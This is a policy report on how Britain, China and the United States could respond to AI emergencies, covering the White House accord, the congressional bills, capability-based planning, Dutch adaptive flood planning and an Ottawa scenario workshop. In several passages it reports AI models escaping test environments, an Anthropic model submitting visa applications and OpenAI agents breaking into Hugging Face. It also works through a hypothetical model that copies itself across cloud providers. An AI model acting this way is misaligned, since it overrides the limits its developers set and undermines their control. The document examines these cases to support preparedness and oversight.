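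Chinese regulators are familiar with the idea. Under a February 2024 draft of the security standard, developers were to watch for AI that copies itself, writes malicious software or helps make biological or chemical weapons.

The proposal has weaknesses, some of which Zhang and colleagues concede. Safety policies cover only dangers that somebody can foresee and measure, and they do little for the response and recovery phases. Companies may underreport problems, and government rules may become rigid. Companies register a model when they are about to offer it to the public, so a developer that used a powerful model only for its own research could cause an emergency before it had to register anything.

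China has already had a small test of its response. In early 2026 its technology companies and local governments rapidly took up OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate a user's accounts and files. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database in February. In March the national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data, and the authorities restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. They could not withdraw the software because anyone could copy it. The episode is some evidence that China can respond quickly, although the potential harm was far below a catastrophe and the government was mostly giving orders to organisations it controls.

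### The White House accord and task force

The American approach depends much more on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed cases in which models had reached systems outside their test environments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

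The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were taking responsibility.

Dates came two months later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the six companies agreed in early December, with SpaceX now named in place of xAI:

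| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | To set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safeguards |
| January 2027 | To adopt minimum standards for those safeguards and try to convene the board committee that checks compliance |

These are useful steps, and a company can easily show that it has taken most of them. But an auditor could start work a month before any minimum standards exist, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Some important developers also did not sign the accord, including Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in December.

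On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. Its two purposes are to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to keep regulation from going too far (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

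A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In the task force's first action, its leaders responded by warning companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study cyber security, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models. Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

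Michael's reporting system could become the most useful part of the American plan, since the government learned of several of the year's shocks only because companies chose to disclose them. Its value will depend on whether companies report bad news promptly. The task force threatened companies without saying what it would do to those that stayed silent, and the June restrictions on Anthropic gave them some reason to fear disclosure. Clear protection for companies that report early would probably produce more information than a vague threat.

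The government has also been secretive about its own standards. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. Some tests have to stay secret, because developers could otherwise train models to pass them. The government could still publish who decides, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal.

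### Powers that Congress might grant

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

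| Proposal | Power to block a model | Power to slow development |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Not a main feature |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Indirect, through the wait for approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government could block a dangerous model and would have evaluators inside companies | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
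| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits would be illegal | Advanced development would pause |

The bills differ most in what happens if officials are slow. A developer that needs approval has to wait for their decision, but if the government only has a power to block, the developer can release the model unless officials act in time. A late decision to block an open-weight model is nearly useless, so the case for requiring approval is strongest for those models. But under an approval requirement, a small or overworked regulator would also hold up harmless models, which is what Sacks fears.

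Controls on release do little about automated AI research, because a developer can use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could notice such research and its limits on growth could slow it, but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time (2^4.5). Congress could shorten the delay by letting the evaluators start immediately and phasing in the other rules.

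Like the bill on reporting job cuts, these proposals will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Tougher rules have some support from both parties. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration in October to require safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The senators also want agencies to test whether models can escape the isolated environments in which developers run them.

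### A shrinking cyber agency and a weekly council

A regulator also needs people who understand the models. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps hospitals, utilities and other operators defend their systems. It has lost about a third of its workforce, according to *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026). *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) puts the departures at around 1,000 and describes a bill that would make the agency assess which skills it still has.

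CISA was also missing from the task force when Trump announced it, Geller noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). Experts warned in his later article, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), that the group could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure without CISA. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now.

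The criticism doesn't apply equally to every agency. The NSA has deep technical skill and CAISI tests models, but neither has CISA's job of helping a small hospital install a patch. Staff numbers are also an imperfect measure, since AI tools may let a smaller agency do more. But CISA lost these people just as AI was making software flaws easier to find, and Congress can pass an emergency budget faster than CISA can replace experienced staff.

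Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, has proposed an AI risks council that would meet weekly. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), she compares last summer's AI incidents with the scattered warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001. OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions when they broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible.

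Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and foreign models. They would discuss the most dangerous plausible explanation for these signs and what the government should do now if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, what remains unknown and steps to reduce the risk. One senior White House official would receive it and could order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

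Easterly says the council would need neither a new agency nor a new law. At CISA she ran a similar partnership in which competing companies shared sensitive information about threats, which gives some reason to think companies would take part in the council. The council would also correct a fault in the present arrangement, in which several officials share the leadership of a task force with a 120-day programme. An official who receives an assessment every week and is solely responsible for it is less likely to neglect a warning.

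Her historical examples are less persuasive than her proposal. People remember warnings that were followed by disasters and forget similar ones that weren't. A council that looks for the most dangerous plausible story every week will raise many false alarms, and its official would take more blame for a missed disaster than for an unnecessary alert. Each assessment should therefore state how likely the story is, and most alarms should lead to nothing more expensive than a test.

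A weekly meeting is also too slow for some emergencies. An incident that could happen on any day would wait an average of three and a half days for the next meeting, whereas in June the Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released its new models. The council would need a duty officer who could convene the members at any hour. Weekly meetings would be enough for slower problems, such as the takeover of Binance's AI tool, which happened nine days before the theft.

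### Who could act on the day

| | Who watches | Who decides | Powers that exist now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The AI Security Institute tests models; the Cabinet Office runs the risk register | Ministers, usually through the COBR emergency committee | Temporary emergency regulations; no law for blocking a model before release |
| China | Regulators register public AI services; the national computer emergency team issues warnings | The national leadership and the regulators | Refusing registration; restricting use in state bodies |
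| United States | CAISI and the NSA test models; companies report voluntarily | The president, the task force and the Commerce Secretary | Export controls; informal pressure on companies |

Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security and existing laws are not enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The government did not use this power even for COVID-19. A British regulation would also have little effect on a model running in an American data centre, so Britain depends heavily on good relations with companies and with Washington. The June restrictions cut off British users along with everyone else, which showed that these relations offer little protection.

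Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that can take over a corporate network without help. Chinese regulators could refuse to register a public service based on the model, but the registration rules might not stop a company from publishing only the weights. America's new reporting system would give no warning, because it covers American developers, and US export controls would not apply to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute could download and test the model within hours, and might be the first to explain publicly how dangerous it is.

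None of the three governments could take the model back, but they could warn the operators of important systems, help them install patches and limit what those systems expose to the internet. In the United States, much of that work would fall to CISA, which has lost a third of its staff.

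## Planning by response capability and keeping the list current

A government can work out what it would need to do about a release like this without knowing how likely one is. In capability-based planning, planners imagine many different crises, work out what a government would have to be able to do in each, and give priority to the abilities needed in many of them. Defence and disaster planners have used this approach for about two decades.

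In August 2026, Isaak Mengesha and four colleagues applied this kind of planning to AI in a pilot study, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They argue that it is easier to establish who could stop a runaway model, and under what law, than to estimate when one will appear. Forecasters' record of predicting dates gives that argument some support.

### Scenarios and ratings

The team chose four classes of threat and asked three two-way questions about each.

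| Threat | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do few or many actors have the AI? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? | Does AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? | Do few or many actors have the AI? |
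| AI and hacking | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Do few or many actors have the AI? | Does AI act without human approval? |

Three two-way questions have eight combinations of answers, so a full set across the four classes would contain 32 scenarios. The team's library had 28 or 29, depending on which of its counts one uses. Covering the combinations systematically keeps planners from repeatedly writing about the crisis they already have in mind. But they can still miss scenarios that fall outside the four classes, such as mass unemployment.

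The team wrote each capability as a function applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "compute", and listed 65 of them. An assessor rates a capability against a scenario with three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and two three-point scales:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it?
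- Effectiveness: from 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis).
- Externalities: from 1 (costs only money and effort) to 3 (does severe or lasting harm to others).

### A model that copies itself

One of the team's examples is an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. The team published no complete ratings for any scenario, so the dates and ratings here are hypothetical. Suppose the model escapes on Monday and the developer tells the government on Tuesday. By Thursday the model is running at three domestic cloud companies, and by the following Monday it has reached a dozen countries.

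The assessor is rating the government's ability to contain compute, which here means making cloud companies shut down particular machines. The first step is to find the earliest moment when containment is needed, a well-meaning government would know that it should act, and the action could reach its target. That moment is Tuesday, because the government knows nothing on Monday.

A shutdown on Tuesday could end the crisis, so it scores 3 for effectiveness. It is necessary because the developer cannot switch off machines that belong to someone else. Other customers would lose service for a while, so it scores 2 for externalities. The assessor judges whether the capability would be deployable on Thursday, the last moment before delay makes it less effective. A government with no legal power to order a shutdown and no contacts at the cloud companies could hardly acquire both in two days, so it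 has to prepare this capability in advance.

A second capability is mobilising institutions, or putting one agency in charge and bringing the others together. It is also necessary, and it costs only effort, but it helps without stopping the model, so its effectiveness is 2. If the scenario threatens human survival, the two capabilities do as follows under the team's five decision rules:

| Rule | What a capability must do | Shutting down machines | Putting one agency in charge |
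|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe harm to others | Passes | Passes |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe harm to others | Passes | Fails |
| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, at no cost to others | Fails | Passes |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly and have no substitute | Passes | Passes |
| Worst-case | The same, in a scenario that threatens human survival | Passes | Passes |

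A government picks the rule that suits its attitude to risk and calculates the share of scenarios in which each capability passes. It then uses the deployable gate, which is not part of any of the rules, to see which of its priority capabilities it must build before a crisis.

### What the pilot found

The results are preliminary. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Matching 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios gives 1,820 pairs, so each full set of ratings requires up to 9,100 answers. The team also tried using language models as raters, but says someone must first check the models' ratings against those of human experts.

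Mobilising institutions and joint action with other countries came first or nearly first under most rules, so coordination was often useful. But it was seldom enough to pass the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions passed in just 4% of scenarios. Containing deployed AI systems had the highest share under that rule, at 32%.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking holds up, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk it will accept. The first steps would be to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check its contacts with developers and allied regulators. This advice is sensible and would take few resources to follow. But the agreement between the rules is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because the rules overlap. All five require at least partial effectiveness, and anything that passes decisive-only or do-no-harm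 also passes no-regret.

In the team's judgement, a government could reliably improvise only one of the 13 capabilities. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was larger for loss of control (62%) and concentration of power (57%) than for biology (38%) and hacking (36%), where existing institutions could handle part of the response.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would work together only 28% of the time. If a response needs all 12, a government that has only 11 may gain very little from them. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from a few people's ratings of crises nobody has seen, and an incomplete response might still reduce the damage. Governments still have good reason to test a whole response from beginning to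 end, since checking each agency separately would not reveal that part of the response is missing.

One scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", needed none of the 13 response capabilities rated. Either the list lacked the right capability, or an emergency response is the wrong way to deal with that problem.

The method identifies which capabilities a government should hold, but it doesn't set triggers for when to invest in contingent ones. The team calls this a real limit. A government that used only this method would know that it needed a shutdown power, but not which test result should lead it to draft the order.

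### Adaptive plans in the Dutch delta

In research on deep uncertainty, an adaptive plan starts with measures that are useful in most futures, keeps more expensive options open, and uses signposts to show when to adopt one of them. The Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from floods and secures its fresh water, uses this approach.

Haasnoot and colleagues describe the Dutch plan for fresh water in the midwest of the country, where salt water may move further up the rivers. The first step was to enlarge a supply channel near Gouda to carry 15 cubic metres per second. If salt becomes a bigger problem, the country can enlarge the channel to carry 24, build another intake upstream, or accept saltier water and change how it uses the land. One signpost is how often and for how long waterworks have to stop taking in river water.

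The designers choose signposts by working backwards from the plan. They list its main decisions and assumptions, then the developments that could force a decision or undermine an assumption, and then what they could measure to detect those developments in time. For example, the Dutch plan assumes that the Rhine can bring at most 18,000 cubic metres per second into the country, because at higher flows it would flood in Germany first. If Germany raised its dikes, the plan could become unsafe even if the weather did not change. American officials made a similar assumption about chip controls before DeepSeek released R1.

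The designers also tested how soon some signposts would give a signal. In simulations of a climate 4°C warmer by 2100, the shortage of rainfall typically showed a clear trend between about 2025 and 2035, and average summer river flow did so about ten years later. Haasnoot and colleagues would call a signal strong if chance alone would produce such a trend less than 5% of the time, and weak if chance would produce it up to 25% of the time. As in the two-step flood plans, a weak signal starts only inexpensive work. An early warning about faster sea-level rise at first led to more research but no construction.

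A Signal Group of experts watches the signposts. The Delta Programme's *Signal Group* lists members from the national statistics office, the weather service and several research institutes, with the infrastructure ministry only as an observer. The group normally advises the Delta Commissioner every autumn, and the commissioner makes recommendations to the cabinet. After an outside evaluation, the group added members from the public health institute and the social research office so it could follow social as well as physical changes.

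The whole programme is also reviewed every six years. *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, from the regional water authority HHNK, reports that the latest review identified which choices still hold, which need adjusting and which need alternatives. The delta commissioner presented the review on 7 September 2026. According to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026), he wants annual water spending to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%, and preparations to start now for replacing a storm surge barrier near Rotterdam.

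Good monitoring doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026) found that nearly three-quarters of the freshwater measures it examined from 2015 to 2021 were late, and that spending on that phase was 40% over the original budget. One monitoring project, a system to measure the flow along a stretch of river continuously, was four years late. Measures often went as planned when the minister shared the cost and regional authorities joined in early. An AI watch list that assigns work to hospitals will need the same cost-sharing and early involvement.

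### Fifteen American scenarios

The United States tried capability-based planning on a national scale in the mid-2000s. *HSPD-8* (2005), a government briefing, describes how officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, listed the tasks each would require, and turned those tasks into a list of capabilities for federal, state and local bodies to maintain.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* counts 12 of the 15 scenarios as terrorism. If every scenario has equal weight, a capability useful only against terrorism can score up to 80%, while one useful only in the other three scenarios can score at most 20%, however common those disasters are. The pilot also weights its scenarios equally, so its ranking also depends on which scenarios the library includes.

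The bias probably harmed the response less than you would expect from the count. In 2005 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that most of the capabilities applied to every kind of emergency, and that the special ones were needed for preventing terrorist attacks. A hospital that can admit 500 injured people in a day can do so after a bombing or an earthquake.

The age of the scenarios was a more lasting problem. Officials had recognised from the start that the scenarios would need revision, but Mengesha and colleagues write that the same set still shaped the capability list long after the threats had changed. The Heritage Foundation's *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process* reports that the scenarios had also become the basis of the National Exercise Program. Agencies that rehearse only the scenarios they planned for can do well in every exercise and still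 be unprepared for anything else. An AI list written in the summer of 2026 could easily have had the same flaw, with 12 entries on hacking models and three on everything else.

### Upkeep of a watch list

An AI watch list needs a keeper as well as an owner for each entry. The Signal Group is a good model for the keeper. It is a small permanent group, drawn from bodies that already collect the evidence, and it reports to one senior official. Its members should include labour economists and trade specialists as well as people who test models. Ministries should not control it, because they may prefer not to hear that a policy is failing. Each entry's owner has to be an official who can give orders. Britain already has a National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 response capabilities in 2026, but Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out which capabilities AI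 crises would require across departments.

An entry should fit on a page. The Delta Programme separated the indicators its decision-makers need to know from those that only help analysts, because many of the people involved did not want the details. For the model that copies itself, an entry could read:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption at risk | A developer can always find and shut down its own models |
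| Indicators | Success in tests of self-copying; escapes from test environments |
| First trigger | A leading model succeeds in half its attempts: within 30 days, the owner drafts shutdown orders and confirms contacts at cloud companies |
| Second trigger | A developer cannot account for every copy: the owner orders the shutdown |
| Owner | A named official and a deputy, with legal power granted beforehand |
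| Capabilities needed | Shutting down rented machines; one agency in charge; joint action abroad |
| Response time | Two days, as measured in the latest rehearsal |
| Reasons to retire it | Cloud companies can detect and stop such copies routinely |

A change that happens just after the owner checks the indicators goes unnoticed until the next check, so the interval between checks should be no longer than the warning time minus the time needed to decide and respond. Suppose an open-weight model will match a dangerous closed one in about 17 weeks. If the government needs two weeks to decide and hospitals need ten to install patches, the owner has to check at least every five weeks.

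The Dutch timetable is therefore far too slow for AI. A review every six years is reasonable for flood defences that can take 20 or 30 years to build, and the latest review took about three years. A workable timetable for a watch list would be monthly checks by each owner, a review of the whole list every quarter and new scenarios every year. A crossed threshold or an unlisted shock would trigger an immediate review.

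New entries should be easy to propose and maintain. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that monitoring built around an existing plan can miss developments outside it, so the keeper also needs some general scanning, reports of near misses and private warnings from developers. The keeper can also look for gaps by checking the pilot's grid for combinations of answers that have no entry. A proposed entry could start with just an owner, who would have six months to find an indicator. Some entries, such as a sudden export ban, may never have a good indicator, and their owners should concentrate on reserves and rehearsals.

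Retiring an entry needs more care. If AI models reach the top score on a test, the owner should replace the test and keep the entry. A quiet period is also a poor reason to retire an entry, because an event with a 5% chance each year has a 77% chance of not happening in five years. An entry can be retired when a permanent safeguard has replaced the emergency response, or when the policy it protected no longer exists. Somebody other than the owner should approve the decision, and the keeper should record the reason in case the danger returns.

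### A rehearsal in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to work through possible futures for AI. The Canadian government's Privy Council Office organised the meeting with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, *AI National Security Scenarios*).

The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for how many developers lead the field. From the 30 combinations, they selected five scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI stalls at roughly its present level. In the second, it comes close to general human ability. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Rival developers control it in one scenario, a single developer controls it in another,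 and nobody controls it in the last. The organisers favoured extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them.

Participants who discussed the stall concluded that AI would transform national security anyway, as more people adopted the systems that already exist. Those who discussed uncontrolled superintelligence expected events to move faster than officials could decide. In the closing session, several people asked for earlier warning, measurable milestones and responses tied to thresholds. They also proposed a government office for advanced AI and legal protection for people who report incidents. One participant said the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest people controlled superintelligence.

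Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide the possible responses into "no regrets" actions, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The no-regrets actions include monitoring incidents and planning a coordinated emergency response, which fits the pilot's high ranking of coordination. The necessary bets include emergency shutdown switches for superintelligence. They suggest that governments may need to carry out both kinds as soon as possible, because the bets might not be ready in time otherwise. Governments can act early on a shutdown switch, but some of the bets conflict with each other. One bet for the stall scenario is to remove rules that slow the adoption of AI, while a bet for the next scenario is to limit adoption internationally. A government can prepare for both but can't carry out both, so it still needs a signpost to show which scenario is unfolding.

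The workshop was only a partial rehearsal for a crisis. It brought together people who would need each other in one, and several said it was the first time such a mixed group had discussed the subject. But participants discussed policy without testing how quickly anyone could reach a decision, and they asked for thresholds but did not set any. A fuller exercise would give officials incomplete evidence, time their decisions and compare those times with the response time in the list entry.

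Even so, a discussion can reveal an assumption that a list should record. The group that imagined China as the only country with superintelligence saw no benefits, and several members thought American control would be safer because the United States is Canada's ally. When asked what would happen if American politics changed, some could only suggest hoping to be on America's good side. Fifteen months later, the Commerce Department's directive cut Canadians off from Anthropic's newest models.
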